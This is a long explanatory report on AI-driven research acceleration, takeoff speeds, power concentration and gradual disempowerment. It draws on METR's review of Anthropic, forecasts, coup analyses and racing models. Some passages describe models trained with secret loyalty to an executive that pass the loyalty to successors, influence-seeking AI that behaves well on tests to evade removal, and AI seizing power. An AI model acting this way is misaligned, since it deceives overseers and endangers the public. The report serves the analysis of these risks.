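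Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

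Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety research and making models more capable. During talks with Anthropic, one METR team member received a job offer from the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the member's work.

METR also saw the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

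### Twelve times the productivity, twice the progress

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains than METR measured. In informal Slack polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and question framing.

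The company's code output has grown even more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In an October securities filing, Anthropic put Claude's share at over 90% for September and code per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 level for the third quarter, though it may have counted code differently in the two documents.

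Progress doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of code, and Anthropic itself said the eightfold increase in code overstated the true productivity gain. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code implies that researchers became more than twice as productive. Greenblatt was skeptical of a separate poll in which Anthropic's researchers estimated a fourfold gain. He argued in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that if AI helped that much, the company would be just as happy to give up AI and have its technical staff work four times as fast, which he thought was very unlikely.

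Amdahl's law partly explains the gap between personal productivity and company progress. Speeding up one part of a process doesn't reduce the time the other parts take. Suppose half the time it takes to improve a model goes to things AI can't hurry, such as waiting for training runs. If AI makes the other half 12 times as fast, the whole process is only 1.85 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12)). The 50% is invented, but the example shows that a large personal gain is compatible with METR's estimate. Anthropic has already run into this problem, since people can't review code as quickly as Claude now writes it.

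### What Claude can do in research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised Claude, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's models. Staff told METR that AI mainly sped up research by assisting people. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers saw early signs that this could change soon.

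Claude performs best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so these results don't show how much Claude could speed up real training runs.

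In another test, Claude worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one. A group of Claude agents closed 97% after 800 total hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and how to score it, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

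Choosing what to do next is harder for Claude. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher took a wrong turn, and asked its models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the work, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher made a good choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. So Claude can often spot a mistake, but its judgment doesn't yet match a good researcher's.

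Anthropic argues that this may matter less than it seems, because great new ideas are rare and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a takeoff inside a large company would be easier to imagine, since AI could greatly speed up this routine work without making the kind of breakthrough Byrnes expects.

### *AI 2027* and the newer forecasts

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes such a takeoff in a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which uses each of its models to help build the next. By early 2026, AI is making the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. In March 2027 the company has an AI that programs better than its best engineers, and by about the end of that year it has superintelligence.

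Mowshowitz thought METR's findings were several months ahead of this timeline. The comparison is loose because the scenario describes how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress, while METR compared the growth of benchmark scores with their growth in an earlier period. But progress was faster than some well-informed people had expected. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

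Forecasts of when AI research will be fully automated still differ by years. The AI Futures Project, the organization behind *AI 2027*, has a mathematical model for estimating this. In METR's *Notes* in February 2026, Kwa described a simpler version with eight parameters, which predicted 99% automation in about 2032. In November, after METR's assessment, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on Claude's share of its research. He projected, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

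Extrapolating from the rise from 1% to 26% in six months assumes that the remaining tasks are about as easy to automate as the earlier ones. But the remaining tasks probably include those that require the kind of judgment at which Claude is weakest, and these could slow down the rest. Kwa's forecast, however, came before the recent acceleration, so its date of 2032 may be too late. Neither date shows how long it would take to get from automated research to superintelligence, because that depends on r and on the need for experiments.

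Like Anthropic, OpenAI is trying to automate its research. According to The Indian Express, the company reports strong progress toward its goal of building an AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment" by March 2028. This goal doesn't require AI to run the whole loop without people.

### Speed now favors whoever has the chips

In 2008, Yudkowsky expected that AI could improve itself with little hardware, which supported the view that a small team could make a sudden breakthrough. Self-improvement as now envisioned favors large developers, because it takes chips to run AIs as researchers and more chips to test their ideas. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests that AI companies can use something like 10,000 times as much compute on their AIs as the public can.

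OpenAI's researchers had about 100,000 times as much computing power as a team with eight H100s. Suppose, in the model of the loop, that the team somehow had equally good software and that research effort rose in proportion to computing power. If OpenAI's first doubling took six months, the team's would take 50,000 years. In practice, adding researchers brings smaller and smaller gains. But even if progress rose only with the square root of computing power, the team would need almost 160 years.

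A small group could avoid this race by finding the kind of method Byrnes expects, or by obtaining one that a large developer had found. After eight doublings of efficiency, eight chips could do the work that previously took about 2,000. But Anthropic's redactions show that at least one leading company is trying to keep such methods secret.

The number of employees may become a poor measure of a project's size. Anthropic expects that if AI does much of the work while people still choose its direction, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A future takeoff might therefore involve as few people as Yudkowsky's basement team, running some of the world's largest data centers.

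## Could one company or government turn a lead into lasting control?

To control the world, the first company to reach superintelligence would have to turn its better AI into weapons, wealth or political influence before its rivals caught up or its own government stepped in. Bostrom calls a big enough lead a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his 2014 definition, in which an actor has technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Kokotajlo notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that an actor with this advantage might be too cautious or too ethical to try to take control, or might try and fail.

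Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives the argument for worrying most about the first project. If its developers solve the alignment problem, their AI will do what the project's governing board wants. If AI research then speeds up enough, the project could soon automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The board could choose to hand power back, but nobody could force it to. If the developers failed at alignment, the AI would hold that power instead of the board. How likely this is depends on how fast the AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts, and how much the project can do without outside suppliers.

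Byrnes expects the AI itself to gain the advantage. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, the world will probably already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs when such an AI appears. If it broke into those computers, it would have a workforce the size of a large country's without building anything. In a gradual takeoff, slightly weaker AIs would already be running on many of those chips, and the owners would have had some time to protect them. A sudden jump therefore makes it much easier for a tiny project's system to overpower everyone.

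### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose a company is three months ahead of its closest rival, measured at the normal pace of AI progress. Its AI then takes over much of the research and doubles the company's pace, which is roughly the speed-up METR estimated for Anthropic on well-specified tasks. In a year the company makes 24 months of normal progress while the rival makes 12, so the lead grows to 15 months. At ten times the normal pace, the company makes 120 months of progress and its lead grows to 111 months, or more than nine years.

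This assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader and never speeds up. If the rival copies everything after three months, the gap can't exceed the leader's last three months of work, which at ten times the normal pace equals 30 months of normal progress. The gap is the same size if the rival doesn't copy anything, but automates its own research three months after the leader did and speeds up just as much.

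The table gives the lead after a year, in months of normal progress.

| What the rival does | Leader at twice the normal pace | Leader at ten times the normal pace |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the normal pace and copies nothing | 15 | 111 |
| Copies everything after three months | At most 6 | At most 30 |
| Copies everything after two weeks | At most 1 | At most 5 |
| Speeds up just as much, three months later | 6 | 30 |

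*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) challenged the assumption that only a sudden takeoff could let one project dominate, but its argument contains an error in this kind of arithmetic. Kokotajlo imagined a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He reasoned that a technological lead of 30 years was probably decisive during and after the Industrial Revolution, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be decisive in the faster version. Leads of that length are fairly common today, and he thought a company could keep one for a few years by hoarding its discoveries.

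He later withdrew the last step because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. His analogy is two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a highway, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Likewise, at the higher speed, the rival in the table's last row is 30 months behind in progress but still only three months behind on the calendar.

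The lead can also shrink. If 90% of a company's new ideas come from public discoveries, those discoveries help its rivals just as much. If shared discoveries alone made everyone's progress ten times as fast, a rival could cover a lead worth three months of normal progress in nine days. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

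By his rule of thumb, a takeoff ten times as fast as the Industrial Revolution requires a three-year lead, so a steady three-month lead would fall far short. A takeoff a hundred times as fast as the Industrial Revolution requires about four months, so three months would nearly be enough. These are guesses from history about technology in general. Nobody knows how many months of extra AI research a project would need before it could disarm an army.

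Kokotajlo still thinks a single company could gain a decisive advantage during a takeoff of several years if progress is concentrated enough. He guesses that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably suffice.

### Could a leader keep its methods to itself?

A leader's secrets now leak quite easily. When OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, it published a graph showing how the model's results improved with more computing power per answer. Forethought thinks this alone made similar models much easier to build. When a company sells access to its AI, rivals can also distill it by training their own models on its outputs. Spies can steal what the company tries to hide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might secure a project to build superintelligence, considers it almost certain that the Chinese Communist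 Party has penetrated every leading American lab.

A rival that stole the parameters of the leader's model would catch up immediately, but it would need chips to keep up afterward. If it had as many chips as the leader, it could run the same AI researchers and keep pace, but with a tenth as many it would probably start falling behind again.

AI could also make secrets easier to keep. In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one reader argued that once AI replaces a company's researchers, almost nobody will know anything worth leaking, and human spies won't be able to get hired there. The company could keep its AIs from leaking more easily than a whole industry of people, and its AI would help defend it against hackers. The reader thought that even a small nation with a head start of years, or maybe months, could then outgrow the rest of the world, unless other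 countries attacked it or cut off its trade.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's review argued that if research becomes ten times as fast while spying and gossip continue at a human pace, the leader can get much further ahead before anything leaks. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would outweigh the effect of shared progress.

Secrecy also costs money. A company that keeps its best model to itself gives up sales that could pay for more chips, and a rival that sells its own model might overtake it. A few months of lost revenue might matter little to a company already far into a takeoff, but earlier on, the loss makes it much harder to keep a model secret.

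### Turning better AI into power

Superior AI doesn't immediately give a company factories, robots or power stations. Forethought estimates that the world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, so a company couldn't overtake everyone else by buying it, even at $1 trillion a year. It would need machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion of them and had nine months before a rival caught up, they would have to double every month:

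$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

The same growth would take nine years at the one-year doubling time that Forethought expects soon after AI reaches human level. Forethought later added that the relevant AI would be the much better AI that exists after a software intelligence explosion, which makes rapid doubling more plausible. It still considers this outcome unlikely, partly because a government would have strong reasons to intervene as the company gained industrial capacity it could use to make weapons.

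A country starts with much more. Economies now grow roughly exponentially, so if two countries grow at the same rate, one that is twice as large as the other stays twice as large. If AI lets a country turn output directly into more labor, growth itself could accelerate, and the larger country would pull away. Forethought illustrates this with a simple equation:

Output after t years = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

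Here Y₀ is starting output and k is the strength of the feedback. If two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1 and k is 0.05, their outputs after five years are 4 and 1.33, a ratio of three to one. After nine years they are 20 and 1.8, a ratio of eleven to one.

However, trade lets the smaller countries pool their economies and grow as one, so the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks it could reach about 70% if AI raised its share as much as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's. But American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad. If their AI showed German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, the robots would stay in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block very profitable sales and risk losing the business to Chinese companies. Forethought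 thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies could restrict sales this way to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had already seized the American government could do the same.

In a discussion with Kokotajlo, Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he didn't think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small organizations often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a company that uses AI to take over the US government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, rather than by going to war. This would probably happen after the company's own AIs had taken over the company.

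### Seizing power from inside

People who want to seize a country have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can refuse orders, and staff can warn the press. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could remove this check. If AI does the work of soldiers and officials, and its makers have trained it to obey one person, that person no longer needs other people to cooperate.

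A developer could also hide a model's loyalty by training it to serve its users normally while secretly working for the chief executive. If that model helps build the next one, it could pass the loyalty on, and an army could eventually be using AI that is secretly loyal to the executive. Control of even a small part of the army might be enough to seize power, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

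Exclusive access to the most capable AI adds to the danger. A few leaders could have it plan a coup, find weaknesses in computer systems or design weapons, while the people who might oppose them would have nothing comparable.

A head of government commands an army and can order it to adopt AI that takes instructions from the top. Much of this could look lawful, so the AI may not need a secret loyalty. A company's leaders get the best models first and employ the people who could plant a secret loyalty in them, but they have no troops. They would have to act before the government understood what they had, or get their AI into the government's own systems. Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to end up ruling the world, because its government starts with far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. That protection fails if the head of government and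 the company's leaders are working together.

A small group has neither an army nor a large developer's data centers. It could steal a model, but the developer would have the same model running on far more chips. An employee of the developer might do more harm than a thief by secretly changing the model's loyalties. To gain lasting control, a small group outside a large organization would probably need the kind of breakthrough that Byrnes expects. The danger would then come as much from the AI as from the people.

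Even a successful coup might not leave people in charge for long. In a discussion of Forethought's work on coups, one commenter pointed out that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to control it while it did so. If the AI was misaligned, they would have given it an excellent opportunity to take power for itself.

### A single project run by the state

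Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the government will take charge before a company can gain lasting control. In "IV. The Project," part of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, under contracts like those between the Pentagon and Boeing, rather than be nationalized outright. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

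His main reason is security. He doubts that any private company could protect its models from determined Chinese spying without help from the intelligence agencies. He also thinks that superintelligence will be a weapon, and that chief executives should not command it, just as they should not command nuclear missiles. Courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained governments, whereas he thinks the labs' special governance structures collapsed when first tested. But AI could replace those officers, so the restraint he relies on may be weakest when the project succeeds.

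Others also expected or wanted such a project. *America's Superintelligence Project* notes that a US commission on economic and security relations with China had recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. The president may already have much of the power needed to carry one out. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the Defense Production Act lets the government control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defense contracts. If the government took the necessary chips for its own project, it could in effect stop everyone else from training frontier models.

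Skeptics of the forecast compare AI to electricity, steel and the internet. Armies depend on all of these, yet governments mostly buy them from private suppliers and keep only the last steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber. AI could follow the same pattern if a model needs a lot of secret data and special tools before it is useful in war. The comparison is weaker if a stolen model can do the work of a whole research department as soon as someone runs it. Training AI also depends on scarce chips that a government could seize, and the internet had no equivalent. But a government may notice too late, when several groups already have what they need.

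Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) also argues that a single project isn't inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, there is room for at least two. Governments can get involved through contracts and partnerships, as they do with other military suppliers. They could also limit a developer's lead, for example by requiring it to sell competitors any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.

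Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that merging American AI companies' work into a single project would do more harm than good. A merger would end the race between those companies, and a project with government protection would be harder to steal from. But it would also be a more tempting target, and China might respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the model. The main drawback is the concentration of power. Competing companies have reasons to expose each other's misconduct and to sell their AI widely. A single project would lose those incentives, and fewer independent experts would be able to detect a hidden loyalty in its AI. Its founders could write checks and balances into its rules, but Forethought hasn't seen a plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them.

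Much of the case for merging rests on the hope that a larger lead over China would leave time to slow down when the AI becomes dangerous. A project that is three months ahead can pause for only three months before its rival reaches the same point, even if AI is advancing so fast that those months contain 30 months of normal progress. Pooling the companies' chips would help only if China didn't speed up just as much.

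By early December 2026, the United States had neither merged the labs nor started its own project. On October 4, President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force coordinates federal policy and is not a research laboratory. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, which puts the deadline in early February 2027. Its members also include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*.

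The announcement came days after six companies signed an accord at the White House on policing their own technology. Trump hasn't said what powers the task force will have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. Clayton's argument that "the risk of not being first is high" resembles Aschenbrenner's, and intelligence and defense officials are now involved, as Aschenbrenner predicted. But the companies still own the models and decide what to build. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs until the end of 2028, so it could still come true.

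### Would other states allow it?

A government that saw a rival approaching superintelligence might attack the project before it succeeded. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose making this threat the basis of a stable peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

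"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state has cause to fear its rival's AI project whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it could gain a "strategic monopoly on power". AI might, for example, find every hidden nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher, or make missile defenses good enough to block any retaliation. The threatened state could respond by secretly corrupting a training run, hacking a data center or, in the extreme case, bombing it. Because each side knows this, the paper argues, neither should dare to make an open bid for dominance.

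Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the United States and China are already in this situation, because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments state clearly which actions would lead to which responses, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

Nuclear history gives mixed support to the idea that rivals could deter a leading AI project by threatening to attack it. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, which shows that great powers do contemplate such attacks. But it didn't go ahead, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A threat that a government might not carry out is a weak deterrent against a project that could decide who rules the world.

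*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sees deterrence as promising because, unlike a race, it would slow both sides. But it expects sabotage only to delay AI, and it warns that an attack could escalate into war. Better computer security could make matters worse. If hacking no longer worked, missiles would be the only remaining threat, and a state might have to choose between starting a war and letting its rival win.

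Each side would also have to know when the other had begun to take off. A data center looks the same from outside whether its software is improving at the normal rate or ten times as fast. METR took about eleven weeks to estimate Anthropic's acceleration, even with the company's cooperation, and a foreign intelligence service might have less information. In eleven weeks, a project moving at ten times the normal pace would make roughly two years of progress.

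Deterrence also offers little protection against some other dangers. A small group training superintelligence on a few ordinary chips would have no giant data center for anyone to watch or bomb. A president who used AI only to seize power at home might not alarm foreign governments enough for them to risk a war.

Kokotajlo has since proposed addressing the detection problem directly in *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap he wrote with many co-authors and discussed on a Lawfare podcast in August 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China make their AI research extremely transparent to each other, so that neither has to race out of fear of what the other might be hiding.

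## How could AI from large organizations cause a catastrophe without a sudden takeoff?

*AI 2040* assumes that the United States and China would race less if each could see the other's progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason to doubt this. It analyzes how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first, and finds that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities.

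Large organizations could cause a catastrophe over several years by racing each other, even if none of them suddenly leaps ahead. They could also come to depend on AI that pursues the wrong goals, or they could stop needing people and therefore stop serving them.

### Racing and neglected safety

In the racing model, each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

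A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to each rival team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, but a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose two companies have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and the enmity between them, e, is 1. The weaker company gains nothing if its rival succeeds, so it would drop nearly all its precautions if that let it win, which could raise its score to almost 0.5. To stay ahead, the stronger company can't set its own safety above 0.3, since 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. It wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the weaker company benefits somewhat from its rival's success and won't take such extreme risks to prevent it. The stronger company can then raise its safety to 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40%.

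When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the winner's safety equals the gap between the top two teams' capabilities divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If there are two teams and their capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the gap is a third on average. At e = 1, average safety is therefore also a third, and the average risk is 67%.

If neither company knows even its own capability, the risk of catastrophe falls to 50%. Each company then expects to win half the time. Giving up one percentage point of safety raises a company's chance of winning by one point, and each extra win is worth s, the probability that the winner's AI is safe. But it also adds one point of risk in the half of cases that the company would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out when s is 0.5.

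The table applies the paper's formulas to a few cases. A higher µ means that capability matters more, compared with cutting corners.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
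| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them. They concede that secrecy could undermine the trust teams need to agree on limits. Their basic model leaves out such agreements, so it doesn't refute the proposal in *AI 2040*. Governments could use what they learn about each other to check whether a rival is keeping a promise to slow down.

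These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking and that every precaution slows them down. In practice, a company whose customers want reliable products may gain from some precautions. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch mentions policy research that found past cases of competitors racing to raise their standards.

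The model also assumes that finishing first brings an enormous advantage. This assumption fits a fast takeoff best, though companies competing for customers over several years face a milder version of the same pressure. The formulas don't depend on a team's size, but a team with no chance of winning puts no pressure on the others, so with current methods the race is mostly among a few large developers.

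### Goals that are easy to measure

An organization can also do harm with AI that it tested carefully, if the AI is very good at pursuing the wrong goal. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how this might happen. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work, but it can't use this method to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can check the answer in time.

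AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that can be measured. Organizations would therefore give it goals such as profit, reported crime or customer satisfaction as substitutes for what they want. These substitutes work at first. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints may begin by solving more crimes. Eventually, the easiest way to reduce complaints may be to hide the force's failures and discourage people from complaining.

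For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. But as the systems become more complex, people need AI to find and fix the faults, and someone has to give that AI a measurable goal too. A country that stops using AI falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people do get richer, so even experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and he doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone recognized the failure.

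The post also describes a more violent ending. Training might produce some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would perform well in training and make themselves useful afterward to gain influence. Tests for good behavior would not reliably remove them, since they would have a strong incentive to behave well on the tests.

Some of these systems would fail visibly. An automated company might take its investors' money and disappear. If people handled such small failures well, they might never see a medium-sized failure that frightened them into doing more. At some point society would depend on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war or a major cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures, and the systems that had behaved well to gain influence would no longer have a reason to behave well.

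In this version people lose control suddenly, even though AI has improved gradually and spread through the economy for years. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he thought it very plausible that they would appear by default. He saw some hope in the fact that developers improve AI in small steps, because a system might learn to do roughly what they want before it is clever enough to gain anything by pretending.

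He expected faster progress to make both problems worse. If a takeoff was fast enough, the problems would arise inside a single AI laboratory before the systems had spread across the world.

### Failures that no single company causes

Critch's stories involve many companies and no single culprit. In the main one, businesses buy software that can do a manager's job. Those that don't automate fall behind, so nearly every company does. The most automated companies start trading mainly with one another, because companies run by people are too slow. Within a few years they replace their workers, who receive generous payments, with software and robots.

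Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to argue in court that the companies are harming consumers. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and countries with strict rules lose business until they relax them. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, including farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

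Critch tells this story several times with different details. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another banks automate instead of being left behind. The ending stays the same because competition pushes every company in the same direction. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person soon rejoins them. Likewise, shutting down one company would achieve little if its competitors took over its business.

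In another of his stories, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each promises massive retaliation if it detects an attack. One day a system reports an attack that isn't happening. It makes little difference whether the system launches the missiles itself or a person trusts the report and launches them.

Critics of the post asked why AI that faithfully served its owners would let them run out of food or air. They argued that an automated chief executive that cared about the board's interests would warn the board, and that keeping people alive would take only a tiny share of such a rich economy's resources. They therefore thought the stories described ordinary misaligned AI.

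Critch replied that the board would have told the AI to stop consulting it so often, because the meetings slowed the company down. All the boards might want every company to slow down, but none could do so alone without falling behind. He also thinks alignment is a matter of degree, so small departures from what people want could add up over a very large number of decisions.

The critics seem right that competition alone doesn't explain extinction, since obedient AIs could help their owners negotiate a halt. But Critch explains how owners could give up a lot of control to AI that follows their instructions. Whether they could regain control would depend on whether they reached an agreement before they relied on the AI completely.

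### Institutions that no longer need people

In Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, the main danger is that institutions stop needing people's work. Votes, strikes and consumer choices would then have less influence. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies pay people to work, and those people's spending then determines what most companies produce.

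If AI does people's work more cheaply, wages stop being the main way money reaches households. Companies then have less reason to make what people want and more reason to supply other automated companies. This change may begin before AI can do a particular job, because workers who expect AI to take over a profession won't spend years training for it. Employers then have fewer people to hire and more reason to automate.

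People could lose power without becoming poorer. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while workers' share of income falls from 60% to 6%. Total wages stay the same, but workers have much less influence over what the economy produces. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages even rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford basic necessities even though the economy looks very rich.

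Governments might similarly lose their reasons for serving people. They now need citizens to pay taxes, fight, staff offices and obey most laws voluntarily. A government that taxes AI companies and uses AI for policing and administration needs much less from its citizens. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. Elections could continue, but officials would rely on AI to write laws that few people understood, and protesters would have little leverage.

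The closest historical comparison is with countries whose governments rely on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments with little need for taxes can become less responsive to their citizens. The evidence is suggestive but limited. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a change in where the government's money comes from. But even an oil-rich dictator needs human soldiers, and a government with capable enough AI might not.

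Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that destroyed the communities that believed in it usually disappeared with them. If AI systems produce and spread most ideas, a harmful ideology could keep spreading without any healthy human community to support it.

Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing AI companies and sharing the money could solve the economic problem while making the political one worse. People would depend on the state for their income when it no longer depended on them. Giving voters more power over the state would help, but it would also reward anyone who used AI to manipulate voters.

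This scenario depends on uninterrupted AI progress, which *Why do we need social singularity?* identified as an assumption. If progress stopped while companies still needed people for much of their work, workers would keep some bargaining power. The scenario also assumes that people won't use AI to protect their own interests. Kulveit and colleagues answer that institutions could gradually stop serving people's interests even if each AI did exactly what its user asked. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

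### AI targeting in the Iran war

Governments already use AI to help decide whom to attack. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, the US military relied on the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence, and suggests targets and weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages about one every 86 seconds, though many teams worked at once and the military had chosen some targets long before. The total reached 13,000 within a month.

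One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that an initial internal military investigation found that US forces were probably responsible.

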